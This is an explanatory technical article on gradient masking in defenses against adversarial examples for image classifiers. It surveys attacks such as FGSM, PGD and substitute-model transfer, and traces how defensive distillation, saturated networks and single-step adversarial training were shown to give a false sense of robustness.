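# Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients in defenses against adversarial examples

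## How gradient-based attacks work and what it means to mask a gradient

Gradient masking is a fault in defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies them. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a pattern too faint to see was added to it. Researchers have since proposed many defenses and have mostly tested them by attacking them. The usual attacks follow the model's gradient, which measures how fast the model's error grows as each pixel changes. A defense masks the gradient when it makes the gradient useless to an attacker but leaves in place the inputs that fool the model, so the attack fails and the defense looks stronger than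 it is.

Whether a defense works depends on the threat model, which specifies what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker may want the model to output any wrong label or a particular wrong label. The attacker's capability is usually defined by a bound, ε (epsilon), on the size of the change to the input. Under the most common measure of size, the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. For small colour images, researchers often set ε to 8/255, about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, and assume that a change this small cannot alter what the picture shows.

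A white-box attacker has the model's weights and every detail of the defense. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or has access only to other models. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the particular defense. Carlini and colleagues regard tests without adaptive attacks as nearly worthless, citing Kerckhoffs' principle that a system should be secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

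### Following the gradient

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model with weights θ does on image x with true label y, and it is large when the model gives the true class a low probability. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed images, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. To do this, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL. A single backward pass through the network computes all of its entries.

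The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Every pixel moves by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. For a linear model this is the worst possible change. For a deep network the gradient describes the loss only close to x, and a step of size ε may overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

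xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here Π is the projection that moves any pixel outside the perturbation bound back to its edge. Attackers commonly run PGD several times, each from a random point inside the bound.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack and also built a defense on it. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples computed against it as it learns. In their formulation the weights should minimize the average, over the data, of the maximum loss that any permitted change δ can cause:

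min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

PGD approximately solves the inner maximization. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that runs from up to 100,000 random starts per image ended at many different points with very similar loss values. The paper conjectures from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but notes that isolated points with a far higher loss might still exist.

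*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) later introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that became a standard. Two are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically, and a third also uses gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help the attack.

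### Why a measured robustness is an upper bound

The result of such a test is the robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. True robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which *no* permitted change causes an error. A successful attack produces an adversarial example, which proves that the model can be fooled on that input, but a failed attack leaves open whether another attack would have succeeded. The measured figure can therefore equal or exceed the true one but, apart from small-sample noise, cannot fall below it.

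Adding attacks can only lower the measured robust accuracy, as long as an input counts as robust only when every attack on it has failed. Suppose one attack fools a model on the first half of the test images and a second attack fools it on the other half. Reporting either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but the true figure is zero. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defended models that lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate of its robust accuracy. A lower bound on robust accuracy requires proving that no adversarial example exists within ε of a given input, which is usually feasible only for networks designed with such proofs in mind.

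*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) shows how far apart the figures can be, using measurements on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. The bound was 8/255, and the entries are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.0 | 28.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Training with clipped gradients | 93.0 | 54.0 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
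| Adversarial training with PGD | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 27.5 |

Someone who ran only FGSM would rank the second network first. Its designer had just capped the size of the gradients used to update the weights in training, and AutoAttack fooled it on every image. The third network lost much less under stronger attacks, as one would hope of a defense that had moved adversarial examples beyond the allowed perturbation size. Even so, 27.5% is only the best bound these attacks could give.

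An attack may fail because the model is robust at that input, because its gradient is masked, or because the tester set the attack up badly. The last cause is common. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. With a version that needs slightly more computation, they got, in all cases but one, a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. For 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They blamed fixed step sizes and an unsuitable loss function, among other things. On one model the gradient was zero at almost every pixel, and dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the classifier's decisions, made PGD far more effective. That case could count as masking or bad setup, and the two are not always easy to tell apart. Masking can also occur without a defense. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for voting data, found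 that some ordinarily trained networks had zero gradients because of the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

### A classifier that rounds its input

One-dimensional examples can show all three causes. Suppose a classifier takes a single number x, rounds it down to the nearest tenth, and answers "low" if the result is below 0.6 and "high" otherwise. The original input is x = 0.55, which the classifier correctly labels "low", and ε = 0.1, so the attacker may choose any number from 0.45 to 0.65.

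Everything from 0.5 up to just below 0.6 rounds down to 0.5, so a tiny change to 0.55 leaves the output and the loss unchanged. The gradient and its sign are therefore zero. PGD starting at 0.55 stays there even after a thousand steps, and the tester records the input as robust. But the classifier wrongly answers "high" for every number from 0.6 to 0.65, which is a quarter of the 0.2-wide range the attacker may choose from.

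Now let x = 0.45 with the same bound. The permitted numbers run from 0.35 to 0.55 and all round to 0.5 or less, so the classifier is truly robust there. PGD again gets a zero gradient, doesn't move, and finds no adversarial example. Because PGD fails in both cases, we can't tell from its failure whether the classifier is robust. For the badly set-up attack, suppose the rounding is removed and the score rises smoothly through 0.6. The gradient at 0.55 is now good, but ten steps of 0.001 end at 0.56, short of the boundary. Ten steps of 0.01 reach 0.65 and succeed.

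In this example, an attacker can succeed without a gradient by drawing permitted numbers at random. The chance that twenty draws all miss the bad quarter is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. A random start would help PGD in the same way, by sometimes landing in the bad quarter.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and in so many dimensions the effects of random changes mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that in a linear classifier with n inputs whose weights all have magnitude m, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by εmn, which grows with n even though no single input moves further. If a coin toss picks each direction instead, the average change is zero and the standard deviation is only εm√n, which for n = 3,072 is about one fifty-fifth of εmn. If changing the class takes a change of half of εmn, a random draw has to land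 almost 28 standard deviations from the average, and the chance of that is below 1 in 10¹⁶⁰. If a tenth of εmn were enough, the attacker would still need tens of millions of draws for one success.

Deep networks are not linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found them to be less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones, so these figures are only a guide to scale. However, experimental evidence supports the same conclusion. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with random noise of size ε added to every pixel, FGSM still fooled it on 86.2% of the images, against 89.4% for a network trained without the noise. Random noise thus has little in common with the FGSM perturbation. Blind sampling is no substitute for a gradient, and a defense that spoils the gradient takes away the practical means of finding adversarial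 examples without removing them.

### Where the term comes from

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot et al., 2016, revised 2017) introduced the term "gradient masking" for defenses that produce a model without useful gradients, for instance by replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the most similar training example. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) later used "obfuscated gradients" for the special case in which the defense's design necessarily masks gradients, through missing derivatives, randomness or very long computations.

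OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a post written with Papernot and Goodfellow, explains the flaw in gradient masking with a thought experiment in which a classifier reports only "airplane" instead of "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A tiny change to the picture no longer changes the output, so the gradient is gone. But the model still classifies the same pictures as cats.

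Papernot and colleagues gave this argument practical force with an attack that never touches the defended model's gradient. The attacker trains a substitute model to imitate it:

1. Collect a small set of inputs of the right kind, such as 100 handwritten digits.
2. Send them to the target model and record the label it returns for each.
3. Train a model of one's own on these inputs and labels.
4. From each input, make a new one by a small step in the direction to which the substitute's output for that label is most sensitive. This doubles the set and adds points that help to trace the target's decision boundaries.
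5. Repeat from step 2 for a few rounds, then run FGSM on the substitute and send the results to the target.

They tried it on a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained and hosted, and could see only the labels it returned. With 150 starting images and ε = 0.3, MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples. When they started with 100 digits drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad, the rate was 78.72%, although that substitute classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly. Against models hosted by Amazon and Google, 800 queries were enough to reach rates of 96.19% and 88.94%. A bound of 0.3 is large, but the digits are nearly black and white and people can still read them.

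Papernot and colleagues found evidence of masking in models they had defended themselves. They trained one on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15 and attacked it with ε = 0.3. FGSM succeeded on 10.12% of images when computed on the model itself, and on 38.54% when computed on a substitute and transferred to the model. The attacker who knew less did better, which makes sense only if the defended model's own gradient was misleading. Defensive distillation, a training method that flattens the model's output around its training points, stopped direct FGSM but not transferred FGSM. When they trained with ε = 0.3, the transferred attack at that size succeeded on only 1.31% of images. They took this as real protection against larger changes, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because all of these attacks took a single step and the result is again an upper bound on robustness.

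The same method works against the rounding classifier. An attacker can ask for the labels of a dozen numbers and fit a smooth curve to the answers. The curve rises towards "high", so its gradient at 0.55 is positive and one FGSM step leads to 0.65, which the real classifier gets wrong. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) concluded in *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, that an attacker can use transfer to evade any defense that hampers the search for adversarial examples without correcting the model's errors. This has held up well as a warning, but the universal claim goes beyond the evidence because transfer does not always succeed.

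### Whether masking at least raises the attacker's cost

A defense can arguably be useful without being perfect. Practical security largely consists of making attacks difficult, and even cryptography protects only against attackers with limited computing power. Mądry and colleagues draw this comparison to cryptography when they limit their attacker to methods that use gradients.

Comparing masking to encryption does little to support it. With a sound cipher, a slightly longer key adds little work for the defender and multiplies the attacker's work enormously. Masking has no similar advantage. The attacker's main work is finding a usable gradient once, after which each further adversarial example takes little effort. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

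The effect of masking also depends on what the attacker can see. Attackers who see only labels never had the gradient, so masking it doesn't hinder them. The secrecy of the weights and the limit on queries slow them down, but an unmasked model behind the same interface would have both. Papernot and colleagues found that more complex models and larger inputs require more queries, but noted that attackers could spread the queries over many accounts. The best case for masking is probably that it can obstruct attackers who estimate a gradient from the probabilities they see. It also hinders white-box attackers, but they are the best equipped to get around it, since they can study the defense at leisure and label as many training images for a substitute model as they like.

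A defender may still have good reason to want a modest delay, for example against unskilled attackers who run published tools unchanged. The evidence that a defense provides this delay would be the hours, queries or money that a competent adaptive attack requires. High robust accuracy under an attack that the defense has disabled does not measure any of these.

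## Defensive distillation: gradients that round to zero

Defensive distillation is a method of training a classifier that made the leading attacks of 2015 fail almost completely. It did so largely by making their gradients too small for the computer to represent. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted it from distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had introduced as a way to compress a large network into a small one. Both methods add a constant T, called the temperature, to the softmax:

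probability of class i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i. At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher T brings the probabilities closer together. The training goes as follows:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the images and their correct labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as T = 100.
2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at T, and record the probabilities. These are the soft labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
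3. Train a second network of the same size on the same images, again at T, with the soft labels in place of the correct ones.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to keep the second network from fitting its training images too tightly, which would make its output change more smoothly around them. They also showed that, for fixed logits, the derivatives of the softmax output shrink as T rises. The finished network runs at T = 1, but they thought its weights would preserve the lower sensitivity. They called this an intuition and left the formal analysis to later work.

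To test the defense, they used their own Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels by a large amount. They took 100 images, tried to make the network assign each to every one of the nine wrong classes, and stopped an attempt once it had changed 112 pixels. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% without distillation to 24.67% at T = 5 and 0.45% at T = 100. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

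They also estimated that an attacker now had to change 14.08% of a digit's pixels on average, up from 1.55%. But they stopped the attack at 112 pixels, or 14.3% of the digit, so the higher figure probably reflects that limit more than the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

They attributed these results to distillation reducing the gradients by a factor of up to 10³⁰. At T = 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 without distillation. They took this as a sign of a smoother model. They also argued that the defense would not start an arms race, because it was unclear how an attacker who knew of it could adapt.

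### How the softmax loses the gradient

Papernot and colleagues used 32-bit floating-point numbers. This format loses precision below about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ and has no positive number below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so most of their gradients were near or below the smallest positive number it can represent.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, traced the small gradients to the change of temperature after training. During training the softmax divides every logit by T, so training makes the logits about T times larger to reach the same probabilities. When the temperature then drops to 1, the logits stay large but are no longer divided. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100.

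For example, suppose an ordinary network gives three classes the logits 5, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. Its derivative with respect to each logit is that class's probability, or that probability minus 1 if the class is the correct one.

| | Correct class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
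| Logits | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Probabilities | 0.976 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| Derivatives of the loss | −0.024 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| Logits × 100 | 500 | 100 | 0 |
| Exact probabilities | almost 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ |
| Probabilities in 32 bits | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Derivatives in 32 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient at each pixel is a weighted sum of the three derivatives, so it is zero too. The softmax is saturated, meaning its output is so close to its limit that changes in the logits barely affect it. FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign. In exact arithmetic, the gradient would be tiny but would still have a sign, which is lost when the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

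Multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change any classification, so it removes no adversarial examples. The earlier argument that a higher temperature lowers the network's sensitivity was wrong because it relied on the logits staying fixed, but training makes them grow to compensate.

### Why using the logits did not help

An attacker might avoid the softmax by taking gradients of the logits instead. The original version of JSMA did this, but Papernot and colleagues used the softmax output when they attacked distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner found that the original version also failed against these networks, for a different reason.

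For each pair of pixels, JSMA computes α, the rate at which the target class's logit rises, and β, the rate at which the sum of all the other logits changes. Among pairs with positive α and negative β, it picks the one with the largest −αβ. Summing the logits gives them equal weight, although most hardly matter. Raising a logit from −100 to −90 leaves that class's probability near zero, whereas lowering the top logit from 10 to 0 can change the classification. JSMA may therefore reject a change that would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, even though this change would help the attacker.

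Carlini and Wagner argued that distillation magnifies this fault by enlarging the logits. That cannot be the whole explanation, because multiplying every logit by the same factor also multiplies α and β by that factor, leaving their signs and the ranking of the pixels unchanged. Distillation must also have changed the logits relative to one another, perhaps by making those of unlikely classes vary more.

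### Breaking the defense

The first successful attack was a slightly modified version of JSMA. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the logits by T, which brought them back to an ordinary size, before taking the gradient of the softmax output. They also ranked pixels by α − β instead of the product, and searched over single pixels instead of pairs. On MNIST at T = 100, the attack made the network assign 96.4% of images to the chosen wrong class, changing 36.4 pixels on average, about 4.7% of the image. On a network without distillation, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They noted that the comparison is not quite fair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but the results show no sign that distillation made the network safer.

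In their longer paper they designed new attacks that do not depend on the softmax at all. To make a network classify image x as class t, the attacker looks for the change δ that minimizes

size of δ + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i. The inner difference is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. It is positive while the attack is failing and reaches zero when the two logits are equal. The constant κ sets how far the target's logit should exceed the others, and is zero in the basic attack. The attack searches over values of c to balance keeping the change small against reaching the target class.

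In the example above, with the second class as target, the margin is 4 for the ordinary network and 400 for the enlarged logits. Its derivatives with respect to the top two logits are 1 and −1 in both cases, so they do not vanish. The margin does not depend on the logits of unlikely classes, which avoids the fault in JSMA.

Carlini and Wagner chose this loss after comparing seven on undefended networks. Cross-entropy, which earlier attacks had mostly used, did worst, partly because losses based on probabilities have very uneven gradients. The average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A weight c large enough to move the attack away from the original image is therefore far too large later, and the attack overshoots. So mild saturation was already hampering attacks on ordinary networks.

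They built three attacks, which measure the size of a change by the ℓ∞ norm, by ℓ₀ (the number of pixels changed) and by ℓ₂ (Euclidean distance). All three succeeded on 100% of images against networks distilled at T = 100. But they counted an attack as successful however large a change it needed, so the size of the changes is better evidence. The table gives the average sizes for randomly chosen target classes.

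| Measure | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₀ (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ₂ | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. This fits their MNIST results well but their CIFAR-10 results less well, because the ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ distances to adversarial examples rose by about 80% on CIFAR-10. Even so, the average ℓ∞ change of 0.023 is still below the common bound of 8/255 (about 0.031).

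They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. When they reran JSMA, its success rate fell quickly as the temperature rose, as in the original study. But with their own ℓ₂ attack, the average distance to an adversarial example had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

### High-confidence transfer

Carlini and Wagner also used the constant κ to break the defense without any gradient from the distilled network. With a large κ, the attack continues past the decision boundary until the target class leads by a wide margin. They expected these high-confidence examples to transfer better, since an example that barely fools one model may not fool a second model with a slightly different boundary.

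They first trained two ordinary networks on separate halves of MNIST. The share of examples that transferred from one to the other rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at about κ = 20. When they replaced the second network with a distilled one, transfer reached 100%, but only at κ = 40. Examples with a larger κ generally need larger changes to the image, so distillation may have made transfer somewhat harder, but it did not prevent it.

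They recommended this as a test for any defense, because it works even when the defense blocks gradients completely. A weak defense may still pass, since adversarial examples do not always transfer.

### The unexplained result with FGSM

In July 2016, the same month Carlini and Wagner published their first attack, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported new evidence for the defense in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. In their tests, FGSM with ε = 0.3 succeeded on 88.03% of the 10,000 MNIST test images without distillation and on fewer than 1.5% with distillation at T = 100.

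Saturation seems to explain why distillation stops FGSM, since FGSM makes no change where the gradient is zero. But Carlini and Wagner wrote that distillation still stopped FGSM when the attacker divided the logits by T, and that they could not explain why. They cited Papernot and McDaniel's report for this result, but the report describes no such division, so the published evidence for it is thin.

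It also has little bearing on whether distillation works. FGSM is a weak attack. Even on an undefended MNIST network, with ε as large as necessary, Carlini and Wagner reached a randomly chosen target class with it on only 42% of images. FGSM examples transferred from a substitute model did fool distilled networks, which Papernot and colleagues described as robust to infinitesimal changes but not to finite ones.

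### The 2017 extension

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that attackers could evade the original defense and named gradient masking as a cause. They proposed a version that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. The first network classifies each training image 20 times with dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons. The variation in its logits measures its uncertainty. The new label divides the probability between the correct class and an added "outlier" class, which gets more when the uncertainty is high. The second network trains on these labels, with an extra loss term meant to counter small perturbations. It can then reject a suspicious image by classifying it as an outlier.

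On MNIST, the new network classified 97.28% of ordinary images correctly, against 98.41% for an undefended one. It correctly classified or rejected a large share of FGSM and JSMA examples up to an ℓ₂ size of about 4. An attack modelled on Carlini and Wagner's could still evade it for κ between 2 and 2.5. Transferred attacks did about as well as direct ones, which Papernot and McDaniel took as a sign that the new version masked gradients less. That is reasonable evidence, but they tested only existing attacks, used only MNIST, and called their evaluation preliminary.

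### Saturation inside the network

Individual neurons can saturate too, just as a softmax can. A sigmoid neuron turns its input into a number between 0 and 1, and its curve is almost flat at both ends. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for every negative input. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) trained networks to operate in these flat regions by adding a penalty to the loss that grows as a neuron's input moves away from the flat part of its curve. They were inspired by the branches of biological neurons, which can behave more like switches than like adders.

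Nayebi and Ganguli's three saturated networks classified between 94.4% and 98.5% of FGSM examples correctly on MNIST with ε = 0.25. Ordinary networks classified at most 5.6% correctly, and networks trained on FGSM examples between 82% and 91%. The researchers also tried stronger attacks, and in some cases, such as turning a 3 into a 7, they could not reach the target class after 30 million steps of Adam, a gradient method that adapts its step size. They attributed the robustness partly to the network's output being so flat that an attacker could change the input a lot without changing the probabilities much.

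Such flatness would also leave an attacker without a gradient, whether or not adversarial examples were nearby. Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained similar networks and examined their gradients. In the saturated sigmoid network, over 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of images every entry was zero, so FGSM returned the image unchanged. On the remaining images, FGSM succeeded 62% of the time.

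Their remedy resembled dividing the logits by T. They reduced the gain of the sigmoids, the factor that multiplies each neuron's input, just enough to get a usable gradient while keeping the outputs close to 0 and 1. They computed the FGSM example on this altered network and then gave it to the original one. Accuracy fell from 96.6% under plain FGSM to 1.7%. For a saturated ReLU network, where the softmax was the problem, they scaled down the final layer, and accuracy fell from 98.0% to 8.4%. Rescaling made FGSM effective on these networks, which makes the reported failure of rescaling on distilled networks seem even stranger.

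Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code and said they could not be certain that the same attack would defeat Nayebi and Ganguli's own networks. They also tested only FGSM. The run of 30 million steps needs a slightly different explanation. The image kept changing, so the gradient was not exactly zero, but it may have been mostly rounding error, in which case extra steps would have helped little. Either way, the defense now had to be shown to be robust under an attack with a stable gradient.

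### Saturation without a defense

The Carlini-Wagner loss avoids the softmax, but it still scales with the logits. Croce and Hein noted that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. For AutoAttack, they therefore introduced the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which takes the difference between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit, and divides it by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits overall. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant leaves this ratio unchanged.

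*Busting the Paper Ballot* shows why such losses matter even for ordinary networks. Its classifiers decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot, a task so easy that the networks became extremely confident without any defense. One image produced the logits 49.2 and −48.6. The second class's probability should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the computation returned zero, and the gradient vanished. A similar image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 kept a usable gradient. For a ResNet-20 trained on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, the gradient was exactly zero at the first PGD step on all 1,000 images tested.

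The researchers could not use DLR because it needs a third logit, and a task with two classes has only two. They kept only the numerator, which is the margin between the two logits and amounts to an untargeted form of the Carlini-Wagner loss. Dropping the denominator removes the protection against rescaling, but the loss still worked here. The table shows ResNet-20's robust accuracy, in percent, under the same self-adjusting version of PGD, run with each loss. The second training set added ambiguous marks.

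| Training images | Loss | ε = 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear marks only | Cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Clear marks only | Margin | 100 | 99.5 | 50.0 | 0 |
| With ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| With ambiguous marks | Margin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At ε = 255/255 the attacker can replace the whole image, so no working classifier can have a robust accuracy of 100%, and the cross-entropy attack must have failed. The margin loss corrected this. The network trained on clear marks still resisted small changes almost perfectly, so masking had hidden its weakness to large changes, but its resistance to small ones may well be real. The network trained with ambiguous marks, which is closer to what an election would need, had no measured robustness left even at 4/255.

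Rescaling the logits also remains a remedy. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, 2025) analysed how underflow and rounding distort cross-entropy gradients, and derived a scaling factor that minimizes the error. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attacks with this corrected loss were stronger than those with plain cross-entropy, the Carlini-Wagner loss or DLR.

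## Single-step adversarial training: label leaking and catastrophic overfitting

The gradients of distilled and saturated networks vanished because of something their designers had added to the training. Adversarial training has no such addition, but it can also mask gradients, especially when the attack used in training takes only one step. Researchers wanted to use single-step attacks to save computing time, because seven-step PGD needs seven extra passes through the network per batch of images, while FGSM needs one.

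The danger is that training computes the attack from the same weights it adjusts. A change in the weights can lower the loss on attacked images either by making the network robust or by weakening the attack, and the training loss does not distinguish between the two.

### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained the Inception v3 image classifier and replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with attacked versions, with perturbation bounds of up to 16/255. One network trained on FGSM examples, and another on a variant that uses the same single step to make the class with the lowest predicted probability more likely. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly under the attack it had trained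 on.

| Attack in training and testing | No attack | ε = 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 87.0 |
| Step towards least likely class | 77.3 | 72.8 | 73.1 | 73.4 | 72.0 |

The first network was more accurate on images attacked with FGSM than on clean ones, where its accuracy was 76.6%. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the loss, and the perturbation it produces is simple and predictable enough for a network to learn to recognize it and infer the label.

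A linear classifier with two classes shows how easily an FGSM perturbation could reveal the label. FGSM adds the same pattern of +ε and −ε to every image of one class, and the reverse pattern to every image of the other. Suppose an image has 3,072 pixel values and ε is 8/255. If a network multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding sign in the pattern and adds up the results, the perturbation shifts the total by 96, up for one class and down for the other. If the pixel values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the total for unperturbed images has a standard deviation of only about 14. The network could then infer the label almost without error from a pattern invisible to people. The signal is less clean in practice, because neighbouring pixels in real images are similar and a deep network's gradient differs from image to image.

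Kurakin and colleagues define a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an image attacked using the true label but misclassifies the same image when the attack doesn't use that label. They re-examined the digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples in 2014 and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed the leaking because the attack caused many more than 79 errors.

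To avoid label leaking, they recommended generating test examples with the label that the network predicts instead of the true label. For training, they preferred a step towards the least likely class or a random one, because the predicted label worked poorly. In a separate comparison, a network trained with the predicted label classified 40.9% of FGSM examples correctly at 8/255, against 37.9% for a network without adversarial training. Label leaking also disappeared with multi-step attacks, presumably because their perturbations are harder to predict.

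However, higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones does not prove that a label has leaked. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect in networks trained on attacks that never used the true label. At some small values of ε, the gradients at the clean and attacked images had a slightly negative correlation. The loss then starts to fall partway along the step, and the attack makes the image easier to classify.

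Training on the least-likely-class step, which avoids the true label, did not make the networks robust either. When Kurakin and colleagues used many small steps of the same kind to attack a network trained this way, it classified 3.0% of images correctly at a perturbation size of 8/255, compared with 1.8% for a network without adversarial training.

### The degenerate minimum

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained this failure by looking at what single-step training minimizes. Such training replaces the maximum loss within the bound with the loss at a single point, x_FGSM. A sufficiently flexible network can make that loss small in two very different ways:

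L(x_FGSM) ≈ max L(x + δ) ≈ 0

L(x_FGSM) ≪ max L(x + δ)

In both lines, the maximum is over all changes δ within the bound. In the first, no permitted change causes a high loss, so the network is robust. In the second, some permitted change causes a high loss, but a single gradient step lands far from it. Tramèr and colleagues called this a degenerate minimum. The training loss is as low as in the robust case, so minimizing it does not favor the robust network.

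A small dip in the loss near the input can make FGSM fail. For example, suppose an attacker can move an input up to 8 units left or right, and the loss rises steadily towards the right, except within one unit of the original input, where it falls. The gradient at the input points left, so FGSM moves 8 units left, to the lowest loss in the whole range. PGD with small steps also moves left from the input, and stops at a local maximum one unit away. But if it starts more than one unit to the right, it reaches the true maximum. FGSM fails here even though the gradient is correct at the input and is neither zero nor tiny, because the loss changes direction further away.

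Tramèr and colleagues looked for this pattern in Kurakin and colleagues' Inception v3, which had trained on the least-likely-class step at bounds of up to 16/256. They compared it with an ordinary Inception v3:

- On the ordinary network, the single-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that a many-step attack reached. On the adversarially trained one it reached 7%.
- The cosine similarity between the single-step and many-step perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02.
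- The average size of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17.

The loss had become sharply curved around the images, as both the last figure and plots of the loss around individual images show. It had not become flat, as it did with distillation, because that would have shrunk the gradient.

Transfer attacks confirmed that the network was less robust than it looked. It misclassified 22.0% of clean images and 26.6% of images attacked through its own gradient. When the attacker computed the perturbations on an undefended network, Inception v4, it misclassified 36.3%. Kurakin and colleagues had expected the network to resist transfer attacks because many-step examples transfer poorly. However, single-step examples transfer well.

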